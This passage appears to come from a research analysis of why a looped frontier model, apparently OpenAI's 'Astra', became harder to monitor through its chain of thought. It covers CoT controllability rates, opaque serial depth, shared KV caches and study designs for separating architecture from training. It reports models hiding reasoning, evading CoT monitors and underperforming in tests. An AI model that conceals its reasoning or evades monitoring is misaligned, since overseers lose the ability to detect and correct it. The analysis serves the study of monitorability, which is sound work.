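OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. That suggestion is probably too reassuring, because the reasoning a task needs may not include what the monitor is checking for, as in Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis task.

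### Control over the CoT

OpenAI also measured Astra's CoT controllability, using instructions like those described earlier. Controllability falls as CoTs get longer, so OpenAI compared models at similar CoT lengths. The table shows success rates for CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and its last column gives the odds, or successes per failure.

| Model | Success rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 0.017 |
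| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.56 |

Astra also did better than the other two on all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. In AISI's own test, Astra succeeded 93% of the time and Sol 48%, but control was much lower over longer stretches of reasoning.

The results had looked reassuring six months earlier, in March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that no current frontier model it tested scored above 15.4% on CoT control. The 36.1% mentioned earlier belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was presumably too old by then to count as current. Larger models had more control, though the effect of size tapered off, and control fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its CoT raised its control only slightly.

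Astra fits only part of that pattern. Its shorter CoTs should be easier to control, but its advantage remains when CoTs of equal length are compared. If Astra is larger than Sol, size could account for some of the increase. But the effect of reinforcement learning has reversed. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased during this training, which had not happened with its previous models. The March result on reinforcement learning came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, so it may never have been a good guide to models like Astra.

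In some tests, models with more control over their CoT were no better at evading a monitor, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a study that OpenAI published in November. More control is therefore a warning sign but does not guarantee more successful evasion, and part of the drop in monitorability may be unrelated to it.

### OpenAI's explanation

Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. He ruled out direct pressure on the CoT and changes in architecture. OpenAI's published evidence supports some parts of this explanation better than others.

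The rise in control during reinforcement learning is good evidence that architecture isn't the only cause of Astra's increased control. If the architecture stayed the same throughout that training, it can't by itself explain the rise. But architecture can affect what a model learns from training, and the Kuhn, evhu and Westover result mentioned earlier raises this possibility. An ordinary model might have gained less control from the same reinforcement learning.

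The system card's statement about architecture is also narrower than Korbak's, since it covers only control over the CoT. OpenAI was "quite confident" that the changes in control were "not differentially due to any architectural changes", but the card offers no experiment to support this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* extended the statement to the whole drop in monitorability.

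OpenAI's use of "differentially" could mean that the new architecture had no effect on control, or that it affected control only by making the model more capable, as any other improvement would have. In the second case, looping could have caused part of the drop, and OpenAI would still attribute that part to capability.

OpenAI adds that Astra's increase in control is correlated with its increase in no-CoT ability. The correlation fits the capability explanation, but almost any two things that improve over the same period will be correlated, and size, data, training and possibly architecture all change between model generations.

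OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not significantly grade the CoT directly during training, but this does not rule out indirect pressure. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons for the decline in CoT monitoring. First, better pretraining has made models smarter without written reasoning. Second, models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, their reasoning now blends with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between the text it grades and the text it wants to leave alone.

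This third reason concerns training conditions and would apply even if the model were no more capable. A model that OpenAI rewards for careful wording in its messages might learn to word its CoT carefully too. Pachocki therefore attributes the drop to more than intelligence, but like Korbak, he does not include architecture among the causes.

The November OpenAI study cited earlier linked some architectural changes to no-CoT ability, and training to control over the CoT. This suggests that architecture may have contributed to what Astra can do without writing, while training separately changed how well it controls what it writes. The September statement about control would then be correct, and looping could still have caused the shorter CoTs. The study treats no-CoT ability and control as imperfect proxies for monitorability, so neither finding measures how much of Astra's drop came from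 architecture or from training. According to Inc. Russia, the study linked declining transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to capability.

### Whether the drop exceeds the earlier trend

Critics replied that a jump in capability could not fully explain the decline, which was too large to fit the earlier trend. They suggested causes besides looping, including accidental grading of the CoT, changes in reinforcement learning, and pretraining text in which people discuss how AI companies monitor CoTs. These are plausible, but the critics had no direct evidence that any of them affected Astra.

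Whether Astra's control over its CoT exceeds the trend depends on the scale. The success rate rose by 14 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to Sol and by 45 from Sol to Astra, so Astra's rise looks three times as large. The odds of success rose elevenfold in the first step and eightfold in the second, so on that scale Astra's rise is slightly smaller. The odds are probably the better scale, because a steadily improving skill tends to gain few percentage points near zero and many in the middle of the range. However, three models are too few to establish a trend or to show that Astra departed from one.

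The case is stronger for no-CoT ability, where AISI's estimate for Astra was 8.6 times its estimate for Sol. Sol came out in 2026, at most eight months before Astra. Even at 167 days per doubling, the fast end of Ward and colleagues' interval, the horizon would grow about 2.8 times in eight months. AISI's figure for Astra would have to be about three times too high to fit that trend. Allowing for some contamination, the difference is still large enough for the critics to have a point.

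An unusually large jump is not enough to establish what caused it. A trend line averages the changes developers made in earlier generations, and OpenAI may have improved pretraining more than usual. OpenAI's main comparison of aggregate monitorability scores was between Astra and Sol, and two models are too few to show a trend.

Some rough arithmetic shows what extra depth might explain. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, experiments with open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers would double the no-CoT horizon. At that rate, a model 2.3 times as deep as Sol would have a horizon 8.6 times as long:

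1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3 and 2^3.1 ≈ 8.6.

Astra could be that much deeper without contradicting what Pachocki said. This estimate probably exaggerates the effect of looping, because extra loops reuse the same weights. The experiments also had several confounders, according to the forum post.

The same post cites an estimate by Joey Yudelson that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors in ShadeArena would take six to eight times as many layers. If so, even a model four times as deep as Sol would be only about 1.6 to 1.7 times as successful at evasion. That is far too little to explain why monitors caught Sol nearly 100% of the time and Astra less than 11% of the time in the underperformance test, although Yudelson's estimate was for different tasks. Greater depth could therefore plausibly explain the jump in no-CoT ability, but it is unlikely to explain the improvement in evasion.

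Researchers disagree about how reassuring the limit on depth should be. Some argue that monitoring 32 layers looped twice should be no harder than monitoring 64 ordinary layers. But the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a limit on depth gives little protection unless it is very low, and that a depth in the hundreds is too high. If he is right, ordinary models can also do enough hidden reasoning to cause trouble, and ruling out looping would not solve the problem.

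Base-model perplexity would be a better basis for comparison than release dates. draganover calls on all frontier developers to publish how it relates to their models' no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done. If Astra's horizon were much longer than its perplexity predicted, something besides better text prediction would have to explain the difference. If it matched the prediction, looping might still be responsible, because a looped model can predict text better than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters. The forum post quotes an estimate that running the same layers twice is equivalent to having about 1.38 times as many parameters.

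### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train Astra's base model again without looping and give both versions the same reinforcement learning. If the version without looping had a separate layer for every layer Astra runs, counting repeats, any difference between the two would come from the reuse of weights. It could instead run Astra's layers only once, but then the difference would also include the effect of depth. If repeating the full run were too expensive, OpenAI could use smaller models from the same training recipe, though these might not respond to the training as Astra did.

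Comparing four models instead of two would help separate the effects of training and architecture. OpenAI could make two copies each of an ordinary and a looped base model, then apply Sol's reinforcement learning to one copy of each and Astra's to the other. If Astra's training lowered monitorability equally in both architectures, the training would be the likely cause. If it lowered monitorability only in the looped model, the cause would be the combination of training and architecture. Researchers could also use this design to test the effect of model-generated data by removing it from one version of the training.

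Earlier checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, would be cheaper to study. OpenAI could find checkpoints of Astra and Sol with the same no-CoT ability and compare how often a monitor catches them on the same tasks. If Astra's checkpoint were still harder to monitor, greater no-CoT ability could not fully explain the drop in monitorability. If the two were equally easy to monitor, that ability would probably explain the drop, but OpenAI would still need to find out whether looping produced it. Checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning could also show whether the empty CoTs appeared when control increased.

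Another option would be to run Astra with fewer loops, if it has a setting for this. Ryan Greenblatt raised the possibility of such a setting as a danger, because OpenAI could later increase the number of loops. The setting would be useful for research if OpenAI stayed within the loop depths used in training. The Ouro experiments went outside that range.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. If the two models have the same architecture and loop depth, a change of architecture cannot have caused this further decline in monitorability, and we would look for the cause in differences in their training.

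## Which quantities to hold equal, and what each choice hides

To test how looping affected Astra, researchers would have to decide which of its differences from other models to remove. The table shows this choice for six of the comparisons described so far.

| Comparison | Varied on purpose | Held equal | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models of different sizes (Lanham and colleagues) | Size | Model series, questions | Accuracy with and without a CoT, inference compute |
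| OpenAI's models of different sizes | Pretraining compute | Average accuracy, monitor | Inference compute, CoT length, unaided accuracy on single tasks |
| Written and latent reasoning | Reasoning mode | Base model, hint effect (roughly) | Accuracy, inference compute, passes over the training data |
| Ouro at different loop depths | Loop depth | Weights, questions, monitor | Inference compute, accuracy, CoT length, whether training used that depth |
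| Nanbeige and six ordinary models | Looping | Prompts, monitor, and roughly one of parameters, stored layers or effective depth | Accuracy, inference compute, CoT length, training, questions scored |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Model generation | Monitor, and CoT length in some comparisons | Capability, compute per token, training, possibly architecture |

Only OpenAI's comparison by size matched accuracy, and none of the six matched inference compute.

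Ferreira and colleagues compared models over a range of hint effects because unequal reliance on hints could distort the monitors' scores. This comparison hides whether one architecture makes a model follow hints more often. Suppose a hint changes one model's answer in 10 of 100 runs and another's in 40 of 100. If the monitor catches 50% of the first model's cases and 70% of the second's, it misses 5 cases from the first model and 12 from the second, even though its catch rate is higher for the second.

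### Counting computation

For each token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. An ordinary model therefore spends about 2 operations per active parameter per token. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), which compares looped and ordinary models at equal training compute, uses this convention and counts looped layers once for every loop:

operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters used once + T × parameters in the loop)

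Suppose a model has a stack of 2 billion parameters and runs all of it 4 times for each token. It uses 2 × 2 billion × 4 = 16 billion operations per token, while the same stack without looping uses 4 billion. So 1,000 tokens from the looped model take as much compute as 4,000 from the ordinary one. The table shows the looped model alongside three ordinary models it could be compared with.

| Invented model | Parameters | Operations per token | CoT length | Operations for the CoT |
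|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4 times | 2 billion | 16 billion | 1,000 tokens | 16 trillion |
| Ordinary, same size and CoT length | 2 billion | 4 billion | 1,000 tokens | 4 trillion |
| Ordinary, same size and total compute | 2 billion | 4 billion | 4,000 tokens | 16 trillion |
| Ordinary, same CoT length and total compute | 8 billion | 16 billion | 1,000 tokens | 16 trillion |

Total compute is 2 × parameters × loop depth × tokens, so a looped model and a comparison model with a different loop depth can't have the same parameter count, CoT length and total compute all at once.

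If the two models have equal size and total compute, the ordinary model gets a CoT four times as long, which will probably make it easier to monitor. That advantage is real if a developer would use the saved computation for more text. But the ordinary model may not need 4,000 tokens, and a researcher who makes it write that much may get padding. Using the 8-billion-parameter model for the comparison instead avoids this problem, but that model can store four times as much knowledge as the one it is compared with, based on Zhu and colleagues' estimate of 2 bits per parameter.

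The rule also leaves out some compute. A model chooses each token from its vocabulary only once, however many loops it runs. Attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, uses more compute as the text gets longer. With a short prompt, attention would use about four times as much compute in the ordinary model over 4,000 tokens as in the looped model over 1,000. At exactly equal compute, the ordinary model's CoT would therefore be somewhat shorter than 4,000 tokens.

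Even when researchers change only the loop depth, CoT length can change too, which affects total compute. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, going from depth 4 to depth 8 doubled the compute per token. Under direct concealment, the smaller Ouro model generated 3% more tokens on Logic, so its total compute rose by a factor of about 2.1. On Health it generated nearly twice as many, and total compute rose by a factor of about 3.8.

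Equal compute doesn't mean equal waiting time either. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, count reasoning steps instead of operations. They concede that this may look unfair in raw computation, but argue that it compares speed reasonably. When a model writes one token at a time, the hardware spends much of its time fetching stored data. The looped models in their analysis recompute the whole sequence in every loop, which takes more arithmetic but keeps the processors busier. Their argument is about looped models that write nothing between loops, so it doesn't apply directly to models such as Ouro.

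### Why equal compute may not give equal capability

Zhu and colleagues found that looped models tend to be more capable than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters. But looped models can be less capable when training compute is held equal. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) trained models of several sizes on fixed compute budgets and found that plain looped models did worse than ordinary ones.

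Adding mixture-of-experts layers changed this result. With a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, a looped mixture-of-experts model stored fewer parameters than the ordinary model but scored slightly higher on a set of benchmarks (37.1 compared with 36.9, each averaged over six training runs with different random seeds). A mixture-of-experts model without loops scaled better still.

A looped model can therefore be the stronger or the weaker of a pair, depending on what the researchers match. If capability affects monitorability, matching on parameters could make looping look harmful and matching on training compute could make it look harmless, even with the same looped model.

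*Parcae* (2026) fixed both the parameter count and the training compute, so a model with more loops had to train on less text. As the compute budget grew, increasing loops and data together worked best. With the parameter count fixed, an ordinary model can use a larger budget only to train on more text, while in the fixed-budget comparison above it could also have more parameters. *Parcae* also found that the gains from running more loops at test time level off. Once they do, counting operations overstates how much extra reasoning a looped model has done.

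More fundamentally, there is no fixed conversion rate between loops and written tokens because the number needed of each can depend on different properties of the problem. Xu and Sato treat a problem as a network of small operations, some of which need the results of others. They prove that a model with a CoT can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations. A latent-reasoning model can solve it in a number of loops proportional to the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, because it can perform independent operations at the same time.

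Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but only 10 rounds if the model adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For this task, 10 loops can replace about a thousand written steps. If each step depends on the previous result, as with instructions that build on one another, a thousand steps may need about a thousand loops.

These results show what some latent-reasoning model could do. The model must be large enough to handle all the independent operations at once, and training may not produce one that works this way. Xu and Sato also prove an advantage for written reasoning. Because a model samples its CoT at random, it can estimate some quantities that deterministic latent reasoning can't. Matching total compute therefore doesn't ensure that two models do the same amount of reasoning, and the mismatch will vary from task to task.

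### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. It matches people's worry about hidden reasoning more closely than total compute does, because a very wide model can perform many operations in parallel without carrying out a long argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate it by breaking a network into simple operations with at most two inputs and counting the steps on the longest path. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

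The paper's example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies (1) and applies an activation function (1), which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies its activation function (1), which takes 4 steps. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), which takes 3 steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

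This method avoids arguments about what counts as a layer. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d (the number of values in its state for each token) and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Looping the whole stack T times multiplies the result by T.

Suppose the 2-billion-parameter stack from the earlier example has 26 layers, a width of 2,560 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. Each layer then contributes 4 × 12 + 15 + 17 = 80 steps. A developer could build an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters by either doubling the width or quadrupling the number of layers.

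| Invented model | Parameters | Layers × loops | Operations per token | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 billion | 26 × 1 | 4 billion | 2,080 |
| Looped | 2 billion | 26 × 4 | 16 billion | 8,320 |
| Wide ordinary | 8 billion | 26 × 1 | 16 billion | 2,184 |
| Deep ordinary | 8 billion | 104 × 1 | 16 billion | 8,320 |

The looped model and the two larger ordinary models, one deep and one wide, use the same compute per token, but the wide model is only about a quarter as deep as the other two. Comparing the looped and deep models tests the effect of reusing weights, since they differ mainly in how many parameters they store. Comparing the deep and wide models tests the effect of depth at equal size and compute.

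*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* takes the same approach as the looped and deep models, but measures text prediction rather than monitorability. It holds effective depth constant and loops only the middle layers. Its models with 2, 4 and 8 loops store about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters as an ordinary model of the same width, and all of them are trained on about the same amount of text for a given compute budget.

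Researchers should use the same method to calculate every model's depth. Finding the shortest possible path through a network is impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives bounds about 28% higher than their hand calculations for Gemma 3. Sheffield and colleagues count more kinds of operation as a single step. Their method gives 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 = 1,922 steps for the 26 layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, compared with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the whole model.

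Matching on active parameters can hide large differences in depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11.4 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth. However, their mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, and they calculated its depth for a much shorter text, so its use of experts doesn't account for the whole difference.

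Depth measures capacity, so a loop that does nothing useful still adds depth. Sheffield and colleagues also say that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is misleadingly high because the model performs long chains of operations that each take very little compute. They regard this as a flaw in their definition.

Opaque serial depth also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the text. A token counts as readable if the model learned to produce it from human-understandable data, no one has added new symbols without a human meaning, and no one has deliberately turned the tokens into a code for something else. If reinforcement learning garbles the CoT, the depth stays the same. Two models with equal depth can therefore differ greatly in how much their CoTs reveal.

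### When loops share memory

The number of loops per token may not limit how long the hidden reasoning can get. A transformer stores the results of its work on earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Each layer has its own entries, so when the tenth layer processes a new token, it reads what the tenth layer stored for earlier ones. This is why information from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token.

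A looped model can keep separate entries for each loop. The first loop on a new token then reads only what the first loop stored for earlier tokens, and the longest hidden path is still T loops. But this takes T times as much memory as a single set of entries, so a developer may let the loops share one set.

Suppose the model runs four loops per token (T = 4) and each loop overwrites the entries of the loop before it. The first loop on the second token then reads what the fourth loop stored for the first token. The model processes that information for four more loops and stores the result for the third token to use. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden path could grow from 4 loops to about 4,000. The model would still have to write tokens to continue, but those tokens could be filler.

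According to Sheffield and colleagues, the paper describing Huginn's design also proposed a version in which different depths share the cache. That version's opaque serial depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. In an ordinary transformer, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so doubling that number adds about one step per layer.

Some designs pass hidden states from token to token without having this effect. Mamba models usually pass them this way when they run, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues assign them only a moderate increase in depth.

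A shared cache lets a model do longer hidden reasoning, though training may not teach it to do so. Developers who report depth should say whether loops share a cache and whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. Pachocki's public statement about Astra's depth included neither detail.

### When adjusting for capability removes the harm

A developer considering a looped design needs to know how many more cases its monitor would miss with that design. A researcher may instead want to know whether a looped model is harder to monitor than an equally capable ordinary one. These questions can have very different answers, and the right adjustment for one can be wrong for the other.

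Statisticians distinguish confounders from mediators. A confounder accompanies the change under study but affects the outcome separately. If a developer introduces looping and better training data in the same model generation, the data is a confounder, because it may lower monitorability whether or not the model loops. A mediator is a step through which the change has its effect. If looping raises no-CoT ability, and the model therefore writes down less of its reasoning, no-CoT ability is a mediator.

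The next three invented models all reveal a forbidden behaviour in 90% of the tasks where they need to write out their reasoning and in 30% of the others, as in the opening section.

| Invented model | Tasks that need writing | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, old data | 80% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% |
| Ordinary, new data | 60% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% |
| Looped, new data | 40% | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54% |

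The catch rate is 24 points lower for the developer's new looped model than for its old one, but half of that drop comes from the data. With the same data, looping lowers the catch rate by 12 points. When the two new models are compared separately on tasks that need writing and tasks that don't, there is no difference in either group.

When ability is held equal, the estimated effect of looping is zero. Looping still does harm, because it raises the share of missed cases from 34% to 46%. Sorting tasks by whether a model needs its CoT, as described earlier, shows how looping lowers monitorability, but not by how much overall.

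When released models differ in no-CoT ability, some of the difference may come from looping and some from training. An unadjusted comparison includes both parts, and adjusting for no-CoT ability removes both rather than only the part due to training. The cleanest solution is to train both architectures on the same data, so that training data can't explain the difference.

Matching on a mediator can also introduce a new difference. To find an ordinary model with the same no-CoT ability as a looped one, a researcher will often have to choose a larger or better-trained model. If size or training also affects how readily a model discloses what it is doing, the comparison will include that effect. Assigning architectures at random wouldn't solve this, because no-CoT ability still wouldn't be randomized.

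A model's ability to answer without a CoT is also hard to measure. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model made to answer this way may underperform, deliberately or not. Fine-tuning it to answer immediately could solve this, but heavy fine-tuning may teach it new abilities. If the methods used to elicit this ability work better on one architecture than on the other, models that look equally able may not be.

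A developer choosing between two models that are equally useful to its customers can reasonably match them on accuracy with a CoT and ask which is easier to monitor. Looping may have helped one of them reach that accuracy, but their no-CoT abilities can still differ, so the comparison captures most of the harm to monitorability. It doesn't show the effect of adding loops to a particular model, because the equally accurate ordinary model will usually be larger or write for longer.

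### A practicable design

A study that could answer both questions would start with four architectures like those in the depth table: a small ordinary model, the same stack with loops, and two larger ordinary models, one wide and one deep, that match the looped model's compute per token. All four would use the same training data, vocabulary and post-training. The looped model would be trained at the loop depth used in the test. Comparing the small ordinary model with the looped one would show the overall effect of adding loops. The two larger models would help separate the effects of computation, depth and reused weights.

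Each architecture needs several sizes and training budgets, because a single pair of models can't show whether a gap grows or disappears with capability. Each also needs more than one random seed, since disclosure may differ between two training runs of the same design. Three sizes and two seeds would already require 24 runs.

The compute needed for training limits how large the models can be. At 6 operations per parameter per training token, three times as many as running the model takes, the smaller Ouro model took roughly 3.6 × 10²³ operations to pretrain. This is about 360,000 times the 10¹⁸-operation budget in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, whose models are probably too weak to write reasoning worth monitoring. Most academic groups would have to work between these scales, perhaps with models of about a billion parameters on school maths. Only a large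 developer could run the study on models like those it deploys.

The researchers would then run every model at several CoT lengths and record:

- accuracy with a CoT and without one, on questions separate from the monitoring tests
- the total operations per answer, including the prompt
- the catch rate and the false alarm rate, for each of several monitors
- how often the behaviour occurs, so that readers can work out the number of missed cases.

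Plotting monitorability against accuracy would show which architecture is easier to monitor at the same level of usefulness. Plotting it against total compute would show which is easier to monitor when both take the same compute to run. The two plots may rank the architectures differently, for example if a looped model is more accurate than an ordinary one at equal compute but less monitorable at equal accuracy.

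Researchers should compare the architectures only at accuracies that both curves cover. If the ordinary models range from 40% to 70% accuracy and the looped ones from 55% to 85%, the data support a comparison only between 55% and 70%. No ordinary model reaches 80%, so any figure for one at that accuracy would depend on how the researchers extended the curve. Even within the overlap, the comparison may be between the strongest ordinary models and the weakest looped ones, so researchers should also report the models' sizes and CoT lengths. If the overlap is narrow, training models of another size will help more than a complicated statistical adjustment.

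All models should answer the same questions, but choosing which questions to score raises the mediator problem again. If researchers keep only questions on which a hint changes every model's answer, they drop those that looping has enabled a model to solve without the hint. This is sensible for a comparison at equal need, but to measure the overall effect, they should also report results on a fixed set chosen before testing. Open-ended questions would make the two sets more alike, because models seldom give the hinted answer to them by chance.

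The uncertainty estimate should reflect the choice of tasks. Thousands of runs on eight tasks can give a precise result for those tasks but little evidence about a ninth. One simple way to account for this is to calculate the gap in monitorability between architectures on each task and see how much it varies.

In the scores that Wang and colleagues published for Ouro, the smaller model's average under direct concealment fell by 5.9 points from depth 4 to depth 8, but the changes on single tasks ranged from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 20. If we treat the eight tasks as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average change runs from about −19 to +8 points. For the larger model, whose changes varied less across tasks, it runs from about −9 to just below zero. With as much variation as in the smaller model, it would take a little over 40 tasks to estimate the average change to within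 5 points. Those tasks would also have to be reasonably independent, so 40 versions of the same maths test wouldn't be enough.
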